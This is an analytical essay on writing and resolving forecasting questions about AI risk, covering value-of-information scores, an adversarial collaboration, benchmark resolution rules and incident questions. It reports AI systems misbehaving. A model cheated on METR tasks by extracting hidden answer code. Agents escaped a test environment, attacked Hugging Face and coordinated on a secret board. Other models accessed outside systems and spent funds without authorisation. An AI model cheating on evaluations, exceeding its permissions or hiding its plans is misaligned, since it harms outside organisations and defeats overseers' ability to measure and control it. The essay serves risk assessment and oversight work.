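The ranking of individual questions is very uncertain, because no difference between two questions in the same group was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A single opinion can also put a question near the top. The question about AI shutting people out averaged 3.55% because one of the eight superforecasters rated it at 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because one unusual person in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That's reasonable, but an organiser should look at the individual ratings before building a question set around such a result.

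The one-minute ratings look especially unreliable. For questions resolving by 2030, their correlation with the same people's 20-minute ratings two months later was 0.03. Every superforecaster who rated the question about deep-learning revenue in the first round gave it a value of zero, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions when they took longer. Some wordings changed between rounds, which may explain part of the difference. Still, filtering questions with such noisy ratings has probably discarded some good ones.

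The scores also depend on people predicting their own future reactions, and nobody can check those predictions until the questions resolve.

The study was also labour-intensive. It took 24 interviews and a team of question writers, and the experts were much keener to suggest questions than to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could generate or filter candidates. Filtering seems the better use, given how badly the one-minute ratings did. A language model could estimate P(c) and P(U|c) for every candidate with little effort, but an organiser should first compare its estimates with careful human ratings on a sample, since it might just reproduce people's snap judgements.

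### Questions that would settle a disagreement

VOI is about one person's beliefs. A developer whose staff disagree about catastrophic risk may also want questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much two people's disagreement about the ultimate question is expected to shrink once they learn the answer to a proxy question.

If two people's probabilities are x and y, their disagreement is

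D(x, y) = KL(x, y) + KL(y, x).

This adds up what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. Then

VOD = D now − [P(c) × D if c happens + P(not c) × D if it does not].

The two people may also disagree about P(c), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they expect to agree more after the question resolves, and a negative result means they expect to agree less.

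In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give "Will AI transform the economy by 2030?" as an example of an almost perfect question. In their example, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if the transformation happens and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives the transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Since they disagree almost entirely about whether the transformation will happen, learning the answer would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

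A question can also be informative to two people and still move their estimates further apart. One example is the interview question on whether 2070 would arrive without aligned AGI. On average, a "yes" would multiply the experts' estimates of extinction risk by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took "no aligned AGI" to mean that there would probably be no AGI at all.

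Suppose a skeptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and a worried colleague who puts it at 20% both give such an event a 40% chance. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate falls to 0.5% and the colleague's rises to 35%. If it doesn't, their estimates move to 1.3% and 10%. On average, learning the answer would remove about 1.6% of the skeptic's uncertainty and 9% of the colleague's, but would increase their disagreement by about 24%. Asking first whether AGI exists and then whether it is aligned would at least show which point they disagree on.

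### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 22 participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population under a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

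The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The project collected about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and then developed four questions for forecasts of about an hour.

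The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the public were responding to AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to agreement.

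These are the median percentages of maximum VOI for some of the questions resolving by 2030:

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster gives at least 5% for extinction from AI | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
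| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0% | 2.43% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

The top question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This scores well because if a superforecaster's peers became much more worried, they would presumably have seen something alarming. But the question doesn't identify what that would be, so a developer wouldn't know what to look out for. A company that asked its staff whether their colleagues would become more worried would have the same problem, and the staff could also influence the answer.

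The more useful question is whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can do all three things. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A "no" would reassure the concerned group somewhat, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

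This was the best question the project found for reducing disagreement between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues expect it to narrow the gap for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Each participant's top-scoring question did better, and would remove a median of 5.3% of their uncertainty in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because taking each person's highest score from more than 30 quick ratings also tends to pick out scores that were too high by mistake.

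Six questions were worth nothing to the median participant on either side. They included the one on economic growth and one on whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are released. Two others were about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. Both sides thought this idea important, but one of the two questions required only four peer-reviewed demonstrations, which one participant said would not be hard to produce. The question about testers covers much of the same ground and did far better, so a weak score may be due to bad wording rather than the subject.

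### Which way a warning sign points

VOI also doesn't show whether a "yes" would make people more or less worried. In the interview study, the experts' estimates of extinction risk would nearly double if AI shut many people out of services or civic life. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that study asked why. Such an event would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it could also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had rated the question. It added that participants in the adversarial collaboration who were concerned about AI risk had expected a different warning sign, AI killing large numbers of people, to lower the risk by prompting governments to act.

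The evidence for that reply is mixed. The concerned group answered two versions of the question about deadly incidents. When they spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of catastrophe after a "yes" was 37%, well above their initial estimate. When they spent an hour on a more careful version, it was 17%. They may have thought harder about how society would respond, or the new wording may have affected their answers. Either way, an organiser should record the direction of each person's update as well as its size, and be wary of a direction based on ten minutes' thought.

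Rosenberg and colleagues call deadly incidents of this kind a "red flag" for the skeptics, meaning an event that skeptics think very unlikely but would find alarming. The median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 1.3% if such incidents occurred, but skeptics gave them only about a 0.25% chance. Events like this belong in a developer's emergency plans even if they make poor forecasting questions.

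### Why so little of the gap would close

The Forecasting Research Institute argues that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less. This isn't always true, since Alice and Bob are 39 points apart and one question would settle almost all of their disagreement. But it does seem to describe the 22 participants, who disagreed about many things at once.

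The two sides disagreed partly about timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A question that resolves in 2030 can provide only a little evidence about that disagreement.

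Low starting estimates also limit how far people can expect their views to move. To be consistent, a skeptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate above 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also mention the possibility that two people picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it holding out against a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a trivial case that only technically counts. Each then reports a sensible update, but to a different event. Asking forecasters to describe the most likely way for the question to resolve "yes" would expose this, and the writer could then tighten the criteria.

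Several questions together might change people's minds when one question cannot. McCaslin and colleagues tested this, though the adversarial collaboration did not. They asked seven of their superforecasters about four of the highest-scoring questions: mass deaths, people shut out of services or civic life, power-seeking, and pathogens. The superforecasters gave a probability for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and estimated extinction risk under each one. Their average estimate of that risk was 0.94% beforehand. It would fall to about 0.3% if all four answers were "no" and rise to about 10% if all four were "yes", which is still below the 16.8% that the study's experts already gave.

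## Writing questions about test results and declared risk levels

A proxy question can have a high VOI score and still resolve for the wrong reason. The adversarial collaboration's question about testers depends on METR or a similar group reaching a conclusion about the best models, so forecasters have to guess which groups count as similar and how firm the conclusion must be.

Questions about test results and risk levels can also have this problem, even though the results are numbers and companies define the levels in writing. In 2025 and 2026, testers revised their figures, widely used benchmarks turned out to contain errors, and OpenAI dropped a risk category while a forecasting question about it was still open. Question writers can prepare for most of this with good resolution criteria.

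### The parts of a resolution rule

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that they credit to Tetlock. If a clairvoyant could see the future, could they say definitively whether the event happened? "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails, because nobody has defined how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. To pass, a question about AI needs seven parts:

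| Part | What it settles | A common gap in questions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Which model does what, on which test | "An AI" might include models that only the developer can use |
| Threshold | The exact number, and whether equalling it is enough | A score of 79.6% may appear elsewhere as 80% |
| Deadline | Start, end and time zone | Results can come out weeks after the model |
| Source | Whose figure counts | The developer and an outside tester report different scores |
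| Fallback source | What to use if the source fails | The publisher retires the test |
| Resolver | Who applies the rule and settles disputes | Nobody has the expertise or the time |
| Void conditions | When nobody gets a score | The developer abolishes the category |

Vague terms can make even simple questions hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a meat product grown from cultured cells for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter.

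The writer also has to decide whether forecasters are predicting what a source will report or what is actually true. Metaculus assumes the latter unless the writer stresses otherwise, and asks for fallback sources in that case. The difference can be large for test results. The answer to "Will METR report a score of X?" depends on METR's schedule and methods. If the question is "Will a model be able to do X?" and METR reports nothing, the resolver has to look for other evidence.

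The conditions for voiding a question need as much thought as its threshold, because they can distort forecasts in the same way as extinction, though less severely. Suppose models have a 50% chance of reaching a given level of ability. If they reach it, there is a 40% chance that the tester stops publishing because its tests have become too easy. If they don't, there is a 10% chance that it stops for some other reason. Voiding the question whenever the tester stops would make the best forecast 40% (0.30 ÷ 0.75) instead of 50%, because the rule discards some of the cases where AI progressed fastest.

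### Checking for a false yes or a false no

A false yes is an event that meets a question's criteria but isn't what its author had in mind. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question on whether a government will nationalise an AI lab by 2024. If the US government took over Ford for its car factories, the question might resolve "yes" because Ford had a division working on self-driving cars.

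The same guide warns about questions whose answers depend on something irrelevant, such as when an AI system will be superhuman at the game Angry Birds. Few people seemed interested in the yearly competition, so the answer depended mostly on whether anyone competent would enter. A question that resolves on METR's next figure has a similar problem, because its answer depends partly on METR's workload. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models, and in the summer of 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a result.

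A false no is the opposite error, where the event happens but the rule or the resolver misses it. This error is easy to make when the event wouldn't be widely reported. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't happen, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer's unreleased model didn't pass a dangerous-capability test in March.

A few checks catch many of these errors before a question opens:

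- Describe the dullest event that would count as "yes". If it is likelier than the event of interest, tighten the criteria.
- Imagine that the event has happened, and work out who would know, where they would publish it, and whether they would do so before the deadline.
- Look up today's value in the named source. If the writer can't find it, the resolver probably won't either.
- Show several people the question and some invented outcomes, and see whether they all resolve it the same way.

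### Error rates for automatically written questions

Language models can now do much of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from news articles and company forecasts. One AI agent searches the web and proposes rough questions, and another adds definitions, dates and sources. Other agents then rate each question on quality, lack of ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it, and the system keeps only questions with the top rating on all three. It drafted 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025 and kept 1,499 after filtering and removing duplicates.

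AI agents also resolved the questions in January 2026. Three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro answered each one, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 joined in when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked a random 100:

| | Found in 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question should have been void | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Agents resolved it wrongly | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

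(The estimated rates are slightly above 3% and 4% because the calculation starts from a uniform prior.)

Bosse and colleagues compare the first figure with the roughly 8% of questions that Metaculus has historically voided. The comparison is encouraging, but the figure's interval includes 8%, and the two sets of questions covered different subjects. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the automatic questions also rejected 8.1% of them as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Some flawed questions evidently resolve without trouble because the situation they fail to cover clearly never occurs.

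All three void questions failed because of their data sources. A US government shutdown stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources never published the figure for the other two. The agents noticed only one of these problems. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking that the criteria allowed the source, and on their own they would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions.

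The agents also tended to answer "no" when the correct answer was "yes". For example, the Gemini agents were wrong about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because they took a lack of search results about an addition to mean there was none. The agents also struggled to extract values from long PDFs, where developers publish many of their test results.

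None of the 12 topics in the set was AI capabilities or safety, so the error rates may be higher for a developer's questions. Automatic drafting still seems worth using, since a person can check a draft faster than write one. Resolution needs more caution. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question with AI help. At that rate, a set of 50 would take about 11 hours, which is manageable.

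### One test, several results

Many questions about AI progress use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, so the time horizon does not measure how long the model can work on its own. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve relating success to task length.

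When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways, and the choice would decide a question with a 24-hour threshold:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | At least 24 hours? |
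|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a question that named this method would resolve "no". But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The criteria therefore need to specify how to treat cheating and whether a figure counts if the tester does not consider it robust.

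A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the task. A question asking whether any model would score 90% in 2026 would resolve "no" on the first score and "yes" on the second.

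The right set-up depends on the purpose of the question. Someone comparing companies should use the standard set-up, whose score the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. If the concern is what a model could do when skilled people use it, the question should use the best result that any documented set-up achieves. The writer has to choose before the scores come out, because afterwards forecasters will prefer the set-up that favours their own forecasts.

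### A figure that changes after publication

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, 2026, and corrected an error in its statistical model 11 days later. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower a 15-hour estimate to 12 hours, so a question with a 13-hour threshold could resolve "yes" in February even though the corrected estimate would be below the threshold.

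METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports it as 12 hours. With a threshold of 12 hours, a resolver reading METR's note would answer "no" and one reading Lee's article would answer "yes". Neither answer would mean much, because METR's 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Other reasonable choices move the estimate by far more than a minute. METR modelled the probability of success on a task of length t as

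P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, it is about 1.2 hours. With h at 9 hours and β at 1, it is 2.25 hours, so the 80% figure can rise while the 50% figure falls.

In METR's data, models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole curve. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The answer to a question about the 50% time horizon could therefore change from "yes" to "no" because a model became more reliable. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online also reduced the 50% figure, to 7 hours 11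 minutes.

The task lengths are uncertain as well. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so any question about a 48-hour time horizon would have depended on extending the curve beyond the data. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

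METR's November 2026 update to its time horizon chart added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should make high estimates more trustworthy. The open-ended tasks could lower a model's estimate even if the model hasn't changed, because models do worse at work that requires judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anyone writing questions about time horizons should expect METR's methods to change again.

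A resolver may revise the score it reports for a test, even if the test itself stays the same. The AI Digest's 2025 survey asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores, risk levels and other signs of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the answers, first gave the year's best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as 66.3%. It later changed this to 72.6%, which would have reversed the outcome of a question with a threshold of 70%.

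Question writers usually handle corrections by setting a reading date. The resolver uses the figure shown on that date, for example two weeks after the deadline, and ignores later corrections. A question sometimes resolves on a mistaken figure as a result, but forecasters know when the resolution is final. If accuracy matters more than a prompt score, the writer can set a later date to allow more time for corrections.

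### Flawed and saturated benchmarks

Some tests turn out not to measure what people thought. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real software projects and checked for errors by people. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

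A model that could pass only the sound tests would score at most about 84%. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was 88% for the end of that year, but the actual result was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted at the time that faulty problems explained the gap, because earlier estimates of the error rate were 5% to 10%. The audit makes that explanation more plausible, though some models may have passed faulty tests by reproducing memorized solutions.

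FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, needed corrections too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43. The 2025 survey's FrontierMath question had already been resolved at 40.7% on the old version. If a question had still been open in June and its rule had named only "FrontierMath", the resolver would have had to choose a version.

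Three months later, Tier 4 was no longer useful for measuring progress. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's figure was 98%. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning models had reached the top of its range. A question about a score of 50% by 2028 would have resolved over a year early. A question about 98% could have led to an argument over whether 97.6% should be rounded up.

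Testers also have little reason to spend money on a saturated benchmark that every leading model passes, so a later question may lack data just when models are strongest. Data can also be missing for more ordinary reasons. The survey resolved its RE-Bench question using a result for Gemini 3 Pro that covered only five of the benchmark's seven machine-learning research problems. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them.

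The criteria can specify the version of the test, the minimum share of problems a result must cover, and what happens if the publisher issues a correction or stops running the test. If scores on the original version continue to appear, keeping that version is usually better because forecasters had it in mind. If the publisher has found serious errors, voiding the question may be fairer than resolving it on a test people no longer trust.

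Starting values go out of date even faster. When the 2025 survey opened, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, and OpenAI's o3 then raised it to 24%. The best SWE-bench Verified score went from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after launch, but some participants had apparently reasoned from the old ones. A question set should show the date of each starting value and invite everyone to forecast again when a new model beats that value.

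Questions that ask for a number also need sensible bounds. Metaculus recommends leaving a range open if there is even a small chance that the answer will fall outside it. A test with a maximum score is an exception, and the writer should state the maximum. The highest possible average on RE-Bench was about 1.82, but some respondents forecast more than that, probably because they hadn't considered the limit.

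### Resolving on a developer's own declaration

Several AI developers publish frameworks that sort dangerous abilities into levels. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels (low, medium, high and critical) in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The 2025 survey asked whether each area would move up a level by the end of the year, and three did. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April, so the question about it was never resolved.

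There is a good case for using such declarations because the developer has access to its own unreleased models and internal incidents, which outsiders see only with its permission. A declaration is public, has a date and takes minutes to check. It also matters in itself because these frameworks tie safeguards to risk levels. Metaculus advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, but it makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, and a named level in a published framework seems to qualify.

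The main objection is that the developer controls the answer. It can delay a declaration, and it may not want to advertise that its product is dangerous. Some people in the 2025 survey expected companies to underreport for this reason, yet OpenAI raised the level in all three remaining areas. This is reassuring, but it covers only one company in one year. When the forecasters are the developer's own staff, some of them may also help make the decision they are forecasting.

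Official wording may also not give a clear "yes" or "no". On August 7, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model would reach the critical level. OpenAI formally placed GPT-6 Astra at that level on September 1. The resolution of a question with a deadline of August 31 would depend on whether "cannot rule out" counts. Developers may also adopt the safeguards for a level as a precaution, without concluding that the model has reached it. The criteria should list these cases and how each one resolves.

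A single risk level can also cover several different events. In the 2023 framework, a model reached "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it could either enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or give anyone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat. Many survey respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated the second, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met. Two separate questions would have shown which danger forecasters expected.

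An outside assessment avoids some of these problems, but it isn't fully independent of the developer. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's critical level for AI self-improvement, based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

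A question about how the company will act can resolve on the company's declared risk level, but a question about what the model can do should resolve on a named test or an outside assessor's finding. Asking both is better still, because it is important for management to know if forecasters expect a model to pass the dangerous-capability test but don't expect the company to declare the level.

In either case, the criteria should include a dated copy of the framework's definition. If the developer later renames the level, the resolver can check whether the new definition covers the same abilities. If the developer abolishes the category, as OpenAI did with persuasion, a panel could apply the old definition to whatever evidence is public. Without a panel, the question should be void, because resolving it "no" would reward forecasters for a policy change that is not evidence about the danger.

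### Rewriting a question clause by clause

Consider the question "Will AI reach a 12-hour time horizon by the middle of 2027?" It sounds precise, but it doesn't give a success rate, a tester or a rule for cheating. At a 50% success rate, the answer may already be "yes". Here is a version that a resolver could use:

| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Will METR report an 80% time horizon of at least 12 hours for a publicly available AI model between January 1 and June 30, 2027? |
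| Event | METR publishes the estimate in this period, for a model that any paying customer can use without special approval when METR publishes. The model's release date does not matter. |
| Measure | METR's main estimate, with its standard treatment of cheating. The ends of the confidence interval do not count, nor does an estimate that METR says is not robust. |
| Threshold | 12 hours 0 minutes or more, before rounding. A statement that the 80% time horizon is at least 12 hours, or too long for METR's tasks to measure, also counts. |
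| Deadline | From 00:00 UTC on January 1 to 23:59 UTC on June 30, 2027. The resolver reads the figures on July 14 and ignores later changes. |
| Change of method | If METR changes its tasks or calculations, the new figures count only if the change moves the estimate for the leading model of January 1, 2027 by no more than 25%. Otherwise the old figures count. |
| Source | METR's time-horizon page. |
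| Fallback source | An archived copy of that page, then METR's published data and code. |
| Resolver | A named person, with a named deputy, neither of whom has forecast on the question. |
| Void | No estimate or statement from the period qualifies for use under these rules, whether high or low. |

Using an 80% success rate makes the answer less likely to lie beyond METR's longest tasks, but the 80% time horizon is more sensitive than the 50% one to the choice of curve. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves could lower the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% one by up to 100%. The clause on changes of method limits this problem, and a 25% allowance slightly exceeds the largest effect of the March correction on recent models' 50% figures.

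The threshold comes from a rough projection. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of just over an hour in February 2026. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier chart suggested, the best model should reach about 16 hours by June 2027. The threshold is 12 hours rather than 16 to allow for some delay, because METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and skips some models. Before opening the question, the writer should compare this projection with METR's November figures and change the threshold if either answer has become nearly certain.

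The void clause prevents a false "no" if METR publishes nothing suitable for six months. Alone, it would also void the question if METR stopped publishing because models had become too capable for its tasks to measure, which would introduce bias. The threshold clause therefore counts a statement to that effect as "yes". Some of the bias remains if METR stops without explanation.

All these clauses make the question slower to read, and some forecasters will read only the title. The title therefore includes the tester, success rate, threshold and dates, and the rest is in the fine print.

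## Writing questions about incidents and company responses

An AI incident can happen months before the public, or even the developer, finds out. In October 2026, OpenAI added four cases to its web page on models that had acted without authorisation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that all four happened in June and that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

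An incident question needs the same parts as a question about a test score. The writer also has to decide how much harm counts, what must have caused it, who can prove it, and how long after the event the proof may arrive.

### How much harm counts

McCaslin and colleagues turned several experts' worries about AI accidents into questions, with very different thresholds:

| Event | Minimum harm | Deadline |
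|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes damage while hiding its plans | $10,000 | 2030 |
| An AI accident that is not entirely due to human error or malice | 100 deaths, or over $1 billion | 2050 |
| Two AI disasters at least two years apart | 200 deaths or $2 billion each | 2050 |
| A large company's AI causes the same type of harm twice | 1,000 deaths or $10 billion each time | 2050 |
| AI kills people within a single year | 10,000 deaths | 2070 |

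The best-known incident of 2026 would meet only the lowest of these thresholds. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on November 16. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, whose security team then spent two weeks on repairs. If ten people did that work at $5,000 each per week, it cost $100,000, which is one ten-thousandth of $1 billion. The $10,000 question would also resolve yes only if a panel found that the agents had concealed their plans. Fortune (2026) reports that they coordinated on a secret messaging board, which might be enough.

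Financial loss is therefore a poor measure of the incidents developers have had so far. It may be better to ask separately whether a model will leave its test environment, enter another organisation's systems, copy or change non-public data there, or interrupt a public service for at least a day. Thresholds for deaths and damage are still useful for more serious incidents.

### What counts as the cause

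A badly set-up test can cause an incident, as can misuse or a system acting against its operators. The July attack seems to have involved both a bad set-up and models acting against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards and meant them to hack only inside the test. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames OpenAI's decision to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

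McCaslin and colleagues used different tests of causation in different questions, and the July attack would not clearly pass all of them:

| Test | July attack |
|---|---|
| It would not have happened without AI | Passes |
| The groups that designed or deployed the AI did not intend it | Passes |
| Analysts cannot attribute it entirely to human error or malice | Passes on OpenAI's account, but is open to dispute on California's |

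If a criminal used a chatbot to attack a hospital, the second test would, oddly, count the damage as accidental, because neither the designer nor the deployer intended it.

A writer can avoid most of these arguments by using the broadest test for whether an incident happened, then asking a panel to choose its main cause from a short list that includes "mixed". The criteria also need to define when a model that was told to hack has exceeded its instructions. According to the lawsuit, a monitoring tool flagged agents on June 27 for searching for weaknesses, and OpenAI thought this was part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other signs that the company missed. A workable rule is that permission covers only the systems named in the test's instructions, and that the incident begins when a model first acts on anything else.

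### The gap between event and disclosure

Consider the question "By June 30, 2026, will an AI model have entered an outside organisation's computer systems without permission?" A resolver who looked for public evidence on that day would have answered "no". In fact the answer was already "yes", as these cases show:

| Incident | Happened | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| A Google Gemini model entered three companies | May | Google confirmed it in September |
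| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people | June | September |
| An OpenAI model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it | June 26 | October |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July | July |

The wallet payment shows the same delay, although it would not count as entering an organisation's systems. OpenAI discovered it only in September, so even a resolver with full access to the company's incident records would have answered wrongly in June.

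The July attack became public quickly because the victim noticed it. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they had already been revoked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI (2026) did not publicly link its models to it until July 21, so a resolver on July 18 could have confirmed the harm but not that OpenAI's models had caused it.

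The slower cases took three or four months to become public. The typical delay is probably longer, because incidents with longer delays are still missing from the list. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, OpenAI had made only 27 cases public, at most about a third. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

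Late disclosure is less likely to cause a wrong resolution when incidents are frequent. Suppose a question is about whether any incident occurred, and each incident has an independent 20% chance of becoming public before the resolver checks. If one incident occurred, the question has a 20% chance of resolving correctly. If five occurred, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Severe incidents are rarer, but they may also be harder to hide.

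These clauses repair most of the damage:

- The event must happen by June 30, 2027, and proof must be public by December 31, 2027.
- The date of the event is the date of the first unauthorised action. If the evidence gives only a month, the last day of that month counts.
- Forecasting closes on June 30, so nobody can gain by waiting for the news.
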